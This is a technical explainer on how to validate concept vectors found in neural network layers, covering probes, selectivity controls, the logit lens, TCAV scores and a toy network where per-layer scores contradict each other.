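# Validating Learned Concepts Across the Layers of a Neural Network

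## What a learned concept is and what has to be shown about it

A learned concept is a property that people can name, such as "striped" in a photograph or "fear" in a passage of text, and that a neural network comes to encode in its internal numbers during training. Training adjusts the network until it classifies images or predicts text well, but nobody specifies which concepts it should encode, so researchers have to look for them afterward. They usually report a concept as a direction, meaning a list of numbers, taken from one place in the network, along which inputs with the concept are separated from inputs without it. These reports can help people check what a skin-cancer classifier responds to or change how a language model behaves. It is easy to report a concept too early, however, because several different findings can be mistaken for evidence that a network "has" it.

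### Layers, activations and concept vectors

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes on a new list. The list that layer $l$ produces for an input $x$ is the layer's activation, $a_l(x)$. In many image classifiers, the activation starts out as a grid, which researchers flatten into one long list. We can think of the network as two parts, split at layer $l$. The lower part turns $x$ into $a_l(x)$, and the upper part turns $a_l(x)$ into the output. A researcher can read information from $a_l(x)$, or change its numbers and run the upper part on the result.

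Transformers, the design behind most current language models, keep a running sum for each word or word fragment (token) of the text. This sum is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds a contribution of its own, $u_l$:

$$a_l = a_{l-1} + u_l$$

Information therefore moves forward by default. What layer 5 writes will usually still be present at layer 20, whether or not any layer used it, unless a layer in between writes something that cancels it.

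To find a concept vector, a researcher first defines the concept by examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the procedure for image classifiers. They collect a set $P$ of inputs that show the concept, say photos of striped objects, and a set $N$ of other inputs, such as random photos, and record one layer's activations on both. Training a linear classifier on these activations gives a list of weights $v$ and an offset $b$ such that, as nearly as possible,

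$$v \cdot a_l(x) + b > 0 \ \text{ for } x \in P, \qquad v \cdot a_l(x) + b \le 0 \ \text{ for } x \in N.$$

The dot product $v \cdot a$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The classifier draws a flat boundary between the two sets, and $v$ points at right angles to it, towards the examples with the concept. The vector $v$ is called the concept activation vector, or CAV. The separation is rarely perfect. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical accuracy at 80 to 95%.

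The other common recipe subtracts one average from another:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_l(x)$$

*Selective Steering* (2026) calls this difference of means the most established way to build a vector for steering a language model. The two methods can produce different vectors. A difference of means records everything that differs on average between the two sets, including unwanted differences, while a classifier may also put weight on entries that only help it cancel noise. Both methods return a vector for any set of examples, and Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV.

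Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied the subtraction recipe to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics about characters feeling that emotion. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, then subtracted the mean across all emotions from each emotion's mean. The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so they also removed the directions along which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text.

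Once a researcher has a vector, steering means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the network runs, $a \to a + \alpha v$. Erasure means changing the activations so that the concept is no longer readable from them, usually by a linear classifier. The simplest attempt, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, write out, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

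$$a \;\to\; a - \frac{v \cdot a}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

Other directions may still carry the concept afterwards.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its strength on a given input is $v \cdot a + b$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. A person or a language model then names the feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strong. A good name predicts when the feature will be active. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that successful prediction does not confirm that the feature has a causal role or that the dictionary is the only one that would have worked.

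### Four claims in one sentence

"The network has learned concept C" can mean at least four things:

- Reading: a probe (a small classifier trained on a layer's activations) can tell whether C is present.
- Sameness: the vectors from different layers are vectors for the same concept.
- Use: the network relies on C to produce its output.
- Specificity: the vector stands for C and not for something that tends to occur along with C.

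Reading is the easiest to establish. The researcher trains the probe on some examples and tests it on others. If the probe does well, the usual conclusion, according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that the network has learned information relevant to the property. This is a modest claim, and many papers make stronger ones.

Vectors for "striped" from an early layer and a late layer share a label because they were learned from the same photos, but they may not represent the same concept. The early vector might respond to alternating light and dark edges and the late one to something closer to animal hide. The layers in between have recombined the numbers, so the two vectors belong to different coordinate systems, and in an image classifier they often differ in their number of dimensions as well. In a residual stream the number of dimensions stays the same, but a later layer can still write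 the concept along a new direction. Nicolson and colleagues define a strict version of the claim that two such vectors represent the same concept. Their definition, layer consistency, requires that adding either vector have the same effect on the rest of the network.

Joshi and colleagues discuss evidence that a network uses a concept, taking as their example a language model that refuses some requests. If the activations at one layer predict whether the model will refuse, this shows only that refusal can be read from that layer, since an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Changing the activations and observing the output can show that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but it does not identify the network's own refusal mechanism. The same paper cites a practical case of the gap between reading and use,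 in which a probe was accurate but steering along its direction did not reliably change behaviour.

Sometimes a network does use the information that a probe can read from it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network from which a probe could read the state of a game board. Editing the activations to turn one square from black to white led the network to make moves better suited to a white tile there. Another method is to remove the direction a probe has found and measure how much worse the network performs, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits to Elazar and colleagues.

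A lack of specificity is harder to notice, because a probe can score perfectly without it. Klein (2026) shows this in *Decodability Is Not Validity* by comparing two scores, $T$ and $T + 0.5N$, where $T$ is the concept and $N$ is a nuisance that may accompany it, each 0 or 1. The mixed score is 1 or 1.5 when the concept is present and 0 or 0.5 when it is absent. Any threshold between 0.5 and 1 therefore reads the concept without error from either score, but only the mixed score changes when $N$ changes and $T$ stays fixed.

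Klein then measured the size of the effect in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one setting, Klein trained probes to predict from restaurant reviews whether the diner liked the service, using reviews chosen so that opinions of the food and the service agreed nine times in ten. Nine Qwen probes were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one, but rewriting only what a review said about the food moved their service scores by 54 to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. For eight such probes in Gemma, the range was 25 to 63%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because there were few probes and fewer than a hundred edited reviews passed the quality filter. The pattern held in a larger sample of 65 equally accurate Qwen probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses, where switching the gender in a biography moved the score by 9 to 42% of the gap between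 the occupations. The systematic shift mostly disappeared when the concept and the nuisance were uncorrelated in the training data. These results concern what a probe's score tracks in the text, and don't establish whether the model computes anything with it.

The correlation can also be in the network's own training data. Nicolson and colleagues trained image classifiers on synthetic shapes. When red and triangles appeared only together, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept. Using ordinary photographs, Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO" and found pinstripes at the top, presumably because CEOs wear pinstriped suits.

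### Harding's criteria for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science ask when an internal state represents something rather than merely varying with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their answers into tests for neural networks. Harding gives three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as components of a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

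The test for information is a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on new inputs is below some threshold. The reasoning runs through mutual information. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, then

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains for someone who knows $h$. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so $H(Z)$ minus the loss is a floor under the information. For a concept present in half of all inputs, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations hold at least 0.8 bits about it.

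Showing that a network uses its information about $Z$ requires an intervention, which Harding calls "ablate". The intervention has to make every plausible probe for $Z$ less certain while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The network's output should then get worse in the expected way. If a network relies on whether a subject is singular or plural, it should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities after the edit. A shift from "is" to "was" would be the wrong kind of damage, because it changes tense rather than number. No experiment can check every plausible probe or every other property, and Harding treats the full test as an ideal that real experiments approach to varying degrees.

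To test for misrepresentation, the researcher looks at the network's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If it does so because an activation wrongly marks "waltzes" as a verb, then moving that activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

Of Harding's criteria, information corresponds to the reading claim and the second to the use claim. Specificity has no separate criterion, but the requirement that an edit leave other properties unchanged covers it. Misrepresentation also covers it to some extent, because errors on inputs where a concept and its usual companion occur separately show which of the two the activation follows. None of the criteria covers sameness, because they apply to activations at one place in the network. A vector could meet all of them at layer 10,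 and this would establish nothing about a vector at layer 20.

Misrepresentation is the disputed criterion. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops it and also objects to tying representation to a single task, requiring instead that the information play a mechanistic role in the system's robust behaviour towards the feature in general. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right serves a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect map would, so correct and incorrect representation do not explain success and failure by themselves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is closer to Harding, and treats it as natural to say that part of a network misrepresents two inputs as the same when this helps explain a wrong label. The dispute probably matters less for testing concept vectors than for the theory. Predicting a network's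 mistakes and then repairing them through the vector is hard to do by luck, whether or not the definition of representation includes the possibility of error.

### Why so much work stays on one layer

Most of the reasons are practical. Each additional layer requires storing more activations, fitting another vector and running the network again for every intervention. Nicolson and colleagues note that analysing all layers may be computationally infeasible and that it is unclear which ones to choose. A single vector is also simpler to report and deploy.

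Researchers choose the layer in different ways. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) tries steering at every layer and keeps the one with the most balanced effect in both directions. Other researchers use the middle of the network, which Billa (2026) describes as the standard heuristic in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. Sofroniew and colleagues computed activations at every layer but show most of their results from one about two-thirds of the way through, and they give separate evidence for preferring that depth. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that used CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision, and found that almost none had checked how differences between layers, or entanglement between concepts, affected the results.

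Studying one layer can provide evidence of reading, use and specificity at that layer, but not of sameness, because there is no second vector to compare. The findings also may not hold at other layers. In Billa's demonstration on two small language models, steering at the middle layer had no effect, while steering at a layer chosen by a per-layer diagnostic redirected the text. A researcher who had tried only the middle layer would have concluded that the vector did nothing. How the researcher chooses the layer also matters. Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe relies on reading alone, and choosing the layer where steering looks best exaggerates the effect of steering unless the researcher measures it again on fresh inputs.

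Testing a concept at every layer is not enough to validate it across layers. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) plots how well the best single SAE feature detects a clinical concept at each depth of eleven models. It requires that the concept be decodable and that it have a causal effect on the output, which roughly correspond to reading and use. But the detection scores do not show whether the features picked at neighbouring depths represent the same thing.

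### A small network to check by hand

Later sections return to the following toy network. Its input contains a concept $c$ and a cue $s$, each either +1 or −1. All four combinations are equally likely, so $c$ and $s$ are independent. For example, $c$ could stand for whether stripes are present and $s$ for whether the background is grassy. Layer 1 holds the pair $(c,\ s)$, layer 2 holds $(c,\ s + c)$, and the output is the second number in layer 2.

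| $c$ | $s$ | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) | (+1, +2) | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | (+1, −1) | (+1, 0) | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, +1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −2) | −2 |

A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ and no offset computes $1 \cdot c + 0 \cdot s = c$ at layer 1 and $1 \cdot c + 0 \cdot (s + c) = c$ at layer 2. It is right on all four inputs at both layers, while guessing would give 50% accuracy.

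## Reading a concept at every layer

In the toy network, one probe reads $c$ perfectly at both layers. Researchers make the same check on real networks by training a separate probe at every layer and plotting its accuracy against depth. The plot is easy to make and shows where a concept is readable. But the accuracy at any layer depends on the probe and the examples as well as the network, and the accuracies at different layers are not independent.

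### One probe per layer

The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it and stores the activations of every layer. For each layer $l$ they then fit a linear classifier,

$$p_l(x) = \sigma\big(w_l \cdot a_l(x) + b_l\big),$$

where $p_l(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ shows the concept and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Every layer gets its own weights $w_l$ and offset $b_l$.

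Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied this to image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. Their probes predicted the network's own 1,000 object classes rather than a separately defined concept. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first of sixteen blocks to 31% after the last, and rose slightly only once along the way. This steady improvement surprised them. It was a by-product of training, which rewards a network for making the classes linearly separable only at its final layer.

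A rise in probe accuracy from one layer to a later one suggests that the layers in between have put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A plateau suggests that the layers are passing the concept along or that the probe has no room left to improve. A fall may mean that the network has discarded the concept or that it has re-encoded it in a form that a linear probe misses, and the plot alone can't show which.

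Probes can also reveal layers that do nothing. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad 128-layer network with a shortcut around the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes detected no useful signal in the bypassed half.

Layers are hard to compare fairly because they differ so much in size. The early layers of an image classifier can hold millions of numbers, too many for a probe. For one network, Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 randomly chosen numbers per layer, a quarter of the smallest layer and about 0.2% of one of the largest. They acknowledged that this favoured some layers but found no fair alternative.

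### From BERT to chess

The best-known depth profile in language research comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They tested eight kinds of linguistic information in BERT, including parts of speech, sentence structure and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). They did not use one separate probe per layer, because information about a phrase may be spread over several. Their probe for layer $l$ received a weighted mix of layer $l$ and all earlier ones, and they recorded how much each new layer improved its score:

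$$\Delta^{(l)} = \text{Score}(P^{(l)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(l-1)})$$

The "expected layer" for each task is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by these gains. If layers 1, 2 and 3 add 10, 5 and 5 points, the expected layer is $(1 \cdot 10 + 2 \cdot 5 + 3 \cdot 5)/20 = 1.75$. Parts of speech had the lowest expected layer, followed by sentence structure, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Older language software ran these steps in roughly the same order.

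The ordering holds on average but leaves out a lot of variation. BERT's input embeddings, which don't yet reflect context, were enough to identify the right part of speech for 89% of words. In many tasks, the probes solved most examples within the first few layers, which Tenney and colleagues attributed to shallow shortcuts. The order could also reverse in individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" a place and switched to an organisation only after they had identified it as the thing being "smoked".

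*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) added training time as a second axis. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any human concepts inside it could not have come from human examples or labels. The researchers chose concepts that conventional chess programs compute automatically, ranging from whether a player has a passed pawn to an evaluation of the whole position. For each concept, they trained sparse linear probes (probes that put weight on few entries) at every block and at many points in training. The resulting "what-when-where plots" show when in training and at what depth each concept becomes readable.

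Many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's internal layers than from its input, so the network had done some computation relevant to them. Many also appeared at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run produced very similar results, which is better evidence than more probes on the first run would have been. McGrath and colleagues describe their results as correlations between concepts and activations and make no causal claims.

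Probes on current language models often do well at most depths, so their accuracy varies less from layer to layer. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at every layer of six models on six labelled text datasets. In the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, their probe detected sarcasm with 93.8% accuracy averaged over all layers and 96.5% at the best layer. Depth mattered more for a small Qwen model on the CounterFact dataset, where accuracy averaged 68.8% over all layers and reached 80.0% at the best layer. They also note that labelled activations in such models are often nearly linearly separable, since an activation can have more entries than there are labelled examples. This makes it more important to know how much of a probe's accuracy could come from its own ability to fit the labels.

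### Accuracy that belongs to the probe

If the activations preserve which word the network is processing, a probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and label it correctly even if the network never represents nouns as a category.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always be a 17 and "run" always a 4. No linguistic knowledge helps with these labels, so a probe can learn them only by identifying words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

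$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose probe A labels nouns with 95% accuracy and learns random labels with 90% accuracy, while probe B scores 93% and 60%. Probe A is more accurate on nouns, but its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is only 5 points, compared with 33 for probe B. Probe B's success is therefore better evidence about the network.

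Probes with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in selectivity, the gap between their accuracy on real labels and on random ones. Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an older language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

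Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The table gives their results for the linear probe, with the random-tag column calculated from the other two.

| Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy is slightly higher at layer 1 than at layer 2, possibly because word identity is easier to recover from layer 1. Accuracy can therefore fall with depth because word identity becomes harder to recover, even when the concept remains just as readable.

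The first row is a different kind of null baseline. The untrained network receives ELMo's trained word embeddings, but the layers that combine words in context have random weights. Its accuracy is within 0.3 points of layer 2's 96.6%, so what those layers learned adds very little on this task. Training them helped more on a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, where the untrained network scored 79.9% and ELMo's two layers scored 89.7% and 84.5%. Alain and Bengio had seen the same effect with images of handwritten digits, where passing them through an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random layers can make information easier to read, so the useful comparison is with an untrained network at the same depth rather than with guessing.

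*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the reasoning behind control tasks. It describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels and so looked unselective, although other tests pointed the opposite way. Random labels do not guarantee that only the probe can be responsible, the paper argues, because the activations may contain what the control task needs. We think this is a real limit on what can be concluded from a single selectivity figure, since low selectivity shows that memorising was possible but not that the probe relied on it for the real task.

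A highly selective probe can still respond to a property other than its target. Klein's probe for opinions of a restaurant's service, for example, can fail to memorise random labels and still respond partly to opinions of the food. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

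A control also has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. If every input gets its own random label, a probe cannot do better than chance on new inputs, however much it memorised, so the control is uninformative. The random labels have to follow something that recurs in the test data, such as a word or a position. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so a probe that used only position would score no higher than the control. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average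 of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) changed the text instead of the labels. They used harmful statements and their negations to train probes without labels at every layer of 16 models, then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in the models that had separated the statements consistently, as expected if the separation depended on negation.

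### Why ten good probes are not ten pieces of evidence

Suppose probes at ten layers all read a concept with 95% accuracy. Their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations, because the probes share their inputs and labels. Say there is a 5% chance that a set of examples contains an accidental cue, such as grass behind every striped animal, that is good enough to produce a high score. The chance that ten separately collected sets all contain such a cue is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten probes use the same set, the chance that such a cue could produce all ten high scores stays close to 5%, because a cue that is readable at one layer is usually readable at its neighbours.

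The residual stream links the layers too. For any probe direction $v$, with $u_l$ again standing for what layer $l$ adds,

$$v \cdot a_l = v \cdot a_{l-1} + v \cdot u_l.$$

If layer $l$ writes little along $v$, the old probe still works there. One early layer could therefore write a concept once, and probes at every later layer would succeed.

Information theory makes the dependence stricter. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's activations and nothing else, so the concept $C$ can reach layer $l+1$ only through layer $l$. The data-processing inequality then gives

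$$I(C; a_{l+1}) \le I(C; a_l),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information from Harding's test. If layer 20 holds 0.8 bits about the concept, then every earlier layer held at least 0.8 bits. Finding the concept at layer 10 as well confirms something that already followed.

The inequality applies to a complete layer with no route around it, which in a transformer means the activations at every token of the text. Many researchers probe only the last token, where information can increase because attention (the part of each layer that moves information between tokens) brings it from other tokens. A last-token profile may therefore rise because information has moved, even if the network has worked out nothing new.

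Probes often improve with depth even though the information cannot grow. Alain and Bengio explain this with a photograph of a lion, shown once as an image and once as a page of raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the image would help someone who had to run away. The toy network shows the same effect in exact numbers if we add a final step that squares the output, so that the four inputs give 4, 0, 0 and 4, and take "$c$ and $s$ agree" as a second concept.

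| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Output | Squared output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about $c$ (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best linear probe for $c$ | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Information about agreement (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best linear probe for agreement | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The network loses information about $c$ step by step, and the probe for $c$ gets worse. Information about agreement stays at 1 bit throughout, but no single straight boundary separates the agreeing inputs from the others until the squaring step. That step changes the form of the information, which raises the accuracy of the probe for agreement from 75% to 100%.

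Probing many layers is still worthwhile because the changes between layers provide information that no single layer does. But ten similar scores should count as roughly one finding about the inputs. Examples collected in another way, or a second training run as in the AlphaZero study, would provide more independent support.

### Reading with the network's own output map

A language model already contains a linear map for reading its last layer. This output map, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every depth, so a researcher can apply the map early:

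$$\text{scores}_l(x) = W_U\,\text{norm}(a_l(x))$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling step that the model applies just before its output. This method is the logit lens, which Billa credits to a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. A concept counts as readable at layer $l$ if the correct token gets the highest score. The lens requires no training, so it cannot memorise labels. But it checks only one way of reading the activations, so a concept may be present in another form even when the lens scores zero. It also suits only concepts that correspond to a token, such as "Thursday", and a concept like credibility has no obvious token.

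Billa compared the lens with a trained nonlinear probe on Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers numbered from 0. The "sequence" task had 433 prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", to which the correct next token is "Thursday". The probe was a small network that corrected the activation before applying the same output map. It was right on 91% of prompts at layer 5. The lens stayed at zero until about layer 18, reached 60% at layer 20 and peaked at 71% at layer 24. Four other tasks gave quite different gaps:

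| Task | Nonlinear probe passes 50% | Logit lens passes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | layer 1 | layer 19 |
| Geography | layer 7 | layer 22 |
| Arithmetic | layer 11 | layer 21 |
| Word changes (opposites, plurals) | layer 19 | layer 18 |
| Analogy | layer 20 | layer 17 |

The lens comes first in the last two rows partly because its threshold is lower. Part of the gap in the other rows comes from applying the final rescaling step to layers it was not made for. A "tuned lens", which learns a correction for each layer, found the concepts two to five layers earlier, but some of the gap remained.

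Billa concludes that these concepts are present early in a nonlinear form, and uses the lens mainly to predict where steering will work. We are less sure that the early layers contain the concepts in nonlinear form. The probe had about 2.4 million trainable parameters for 433 sequence prompts, and the paper reports no control task for it. Early layers could copy the word "Wednesday" to the final comma, and the probe could then learn by itself that Thursday comes next. A suitable control would assign each day, month and letter a random successor and test whether the probe learned these successors equally well at layer 5.

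A conflicting result in the same paper is that a linear probe trained on labels exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, including layer 0, on all five tasks. If the result is sound, the early information was linearly readable along directions that the output map does not use. But the accuracy may be misleading, because the groups were probably very unequal. The steering experiment on sequences compared 10 prompts answered by "November" with 423 others, and if the probe separated the same groups, always guessing "other" would have been right 97.7% of the time. Gemma "has" the next item in a sequence at layer 0, layer 1 or layer 19, depending on the method used to read it.

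### Several peaks per concept

A depth profile does not need a probe at all. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measures how far apart two groups of activations are at each layer, relative to their spread:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar a_l^{+} - \bar a_l^{-} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_l^{+} + V_l^{-}\right)}}$$

The numerator is the length of the difference of means, and $V_l^{+}$ and $V_l^{-}$ are the total variances within the groups with and without the concept. If the means are 3 apart and each group has a total variance of 9, then $S = 1$. Computing $S$ requires no training, so there is no risk of memorising the examples, but the curve is only a rough guide to how readable the concept is at each layer. A classifier can separate the groups much better at one layer than at another with the same $S$, because $S$ ignores the direction in which each group is spread out.

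Henry computed these curves for seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment, in 35 language models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Many curves had more than one peak, with an average of 2.20 regions per concept per model. In OPT-2.7B, which has 32 layers, causation peaked at layers 1, 4 and 23, so reporting only the highest peak would miss two of them. The number of regions depends on what counts as a peak. In GPT-2-XL, a threshold of 10% of the curve's maximum gave seven regions across the seven concepts, and lowering it to 0.5% gave ten.

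The second version, from August 2026, corrects the first heavily. The average number of regions had been 3.4, and the main peak for credibility in GPT-2-XL moved from layer 29 to layer 45 of 48 after Henry recomputed the results on the full 250 pairs of texts per concept. The new version withdraws the claims that:

- instruction tuning shifts concepts in a way that depends on the base model
- the change from a shallow peak's direction to a deep peak's direction is abrupt
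- the type of attention determines which layer is best for extracting a concept
- the curve predicts in advance whether a model stores a concept redundantly

It also downgrades its "direct evidence" that concepts reuse the same directions to a suggestive observation. None of the seven predictions that Henry published before the main analysis is confirmed:

| Prediction | Verdict in the second version |
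|---|---|
| Removing a concept works best in the middle of its region | Not supported |
| Concepts appear in a consistent order across models | Not supported |
| More abstract concepts have wider regions | Exploratory, with too few concepts for a test |
| Late loss of separation depends on how the output map arranges related words | Not testable, because it assumed a single peak |
| Regions at matching depths align across models | Deferred (previously "supported") |
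| Shallow peaks reflect single words and deep peaks reflect combinations | Not supported |
| Architecture, and not size, determines whether there are several peaks | Indeterminate |

The failed prediction about order bears on the BERT result because it concerned whether a similar regularity holds across models. Henry compared each model's ordering with the average ordering, using a score that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The median over 29 models was 0.05, whereas the first version reported 0.473. Taking each concept's depth from its tallest peak, instead of its highest-scoring region, raises the median to 0.43. A companion study of 17 concepts found 0.404. A moderate tendency may well exist, but a result that depends this much on how a concept's depth is defined is weak support for a general pipeline.

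The curves also depend on the example texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the texts for the seven concepts, so the curves measure that model's version of each concept. When Henry repeated the analysis on four models with texts from 14 generators, the order of broad categories stayed the same, but a concept's peak typically moved by about 9% of the network's depth, or three layers in a 32-layer model. The pairs for moral valence contrasted good with bad instead of moral content with its absence, so their curve tracked the wrong concept, although it was stable and easy to measure.

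## Whether concept vectors from different layers agree

Probes at layers 5 and 20 can both detect "striped" without error, yet their vectors may affect the network differently. Researchers can compare the vectors by shifting the activations along each one. If the vectors represent the same concept, both shifts should change the rest of the computation in the same way.

### The TCAV score

The most common measure of such a push comes from the paper in which Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs. Let $h_l(a)$ be the upper part of the network, which turns layer $l$'s activation into a score for one class, such as "zebra". The sensitivity of an input $x$ is the rate at which that score rises for a very small step along the concept vector $v_l$:

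$$S_l(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_l(a_l(x) + \epsilon v_l) - h_l(a_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_l(a_l(x)) \cdot v_l$$

The gradient $\nabla h_l$ lists how fast the class score rises with each entry of the activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs $X$ with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_l = \frac{|\{x \in X : S_l(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

If a small step along the "striped" concept vector raises the zebra score for 85 of 100 zebra photos, the TCAV score is 0.85. A score near 1 suggests that the concept counts towards the class, and a score near 0 suggests that it counts against the class. A tiny rise counts as much as a large one because the TCAV score depends only on the sign of each change.

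Even a meaningless vector has a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each with a new set of random images as negative examples, and test whether the mean score differs from 0.5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a related practice, reporting the mean score over several random sets. Nicolson and colleagues use 30 vectors per concept and compare their scores with a null baseline from vectors that separate one random set of images from another. This baseline is usually close to 0.5.

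### Perfect probes with contradictory scores

The toy network shows how concept vectors from two layers can disagree even without noise. Layer 1 holds $(c,\ s)$, layer 2 holds $(c,\ s + c)$, and the output is the second number in layer 2. We can treat the output as a class score and all four inputs as members of the class.

Many researchers obtain CAVs from a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. At layer 1, this gives the vector $(1, 0)$. At layer 2, the nearest examples on opposite sides are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so the vector is again $(1, 0)$. Both classifiers predict $c$ perfectly.

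Seen from layer 1, the output is the sum of the two numbers, so its gradient is $(1, 1)$. Seen from layer 2, it is just the second number, and its gradient is $(0, 1)$. The sensitivities are therefore

$$(1,1)\cdot(1,0) = 1 \quad \text{at layer 1}, \qquad (0,1)\cdot(1,0) = 0 \quad \text{at layer 2}.$$

Changing $c$ from −1 to +1 with $s$ fixed always raises the output by 2. The directional derivative at each layer is the same for every input, which makes the TCAV score 1 at layer 1 and 0 at layer 2. The usual reading of these scores is that the concept always counts towards the class at layer 1 and always against it at layer 2, but the reading at layer 2 is wrong.

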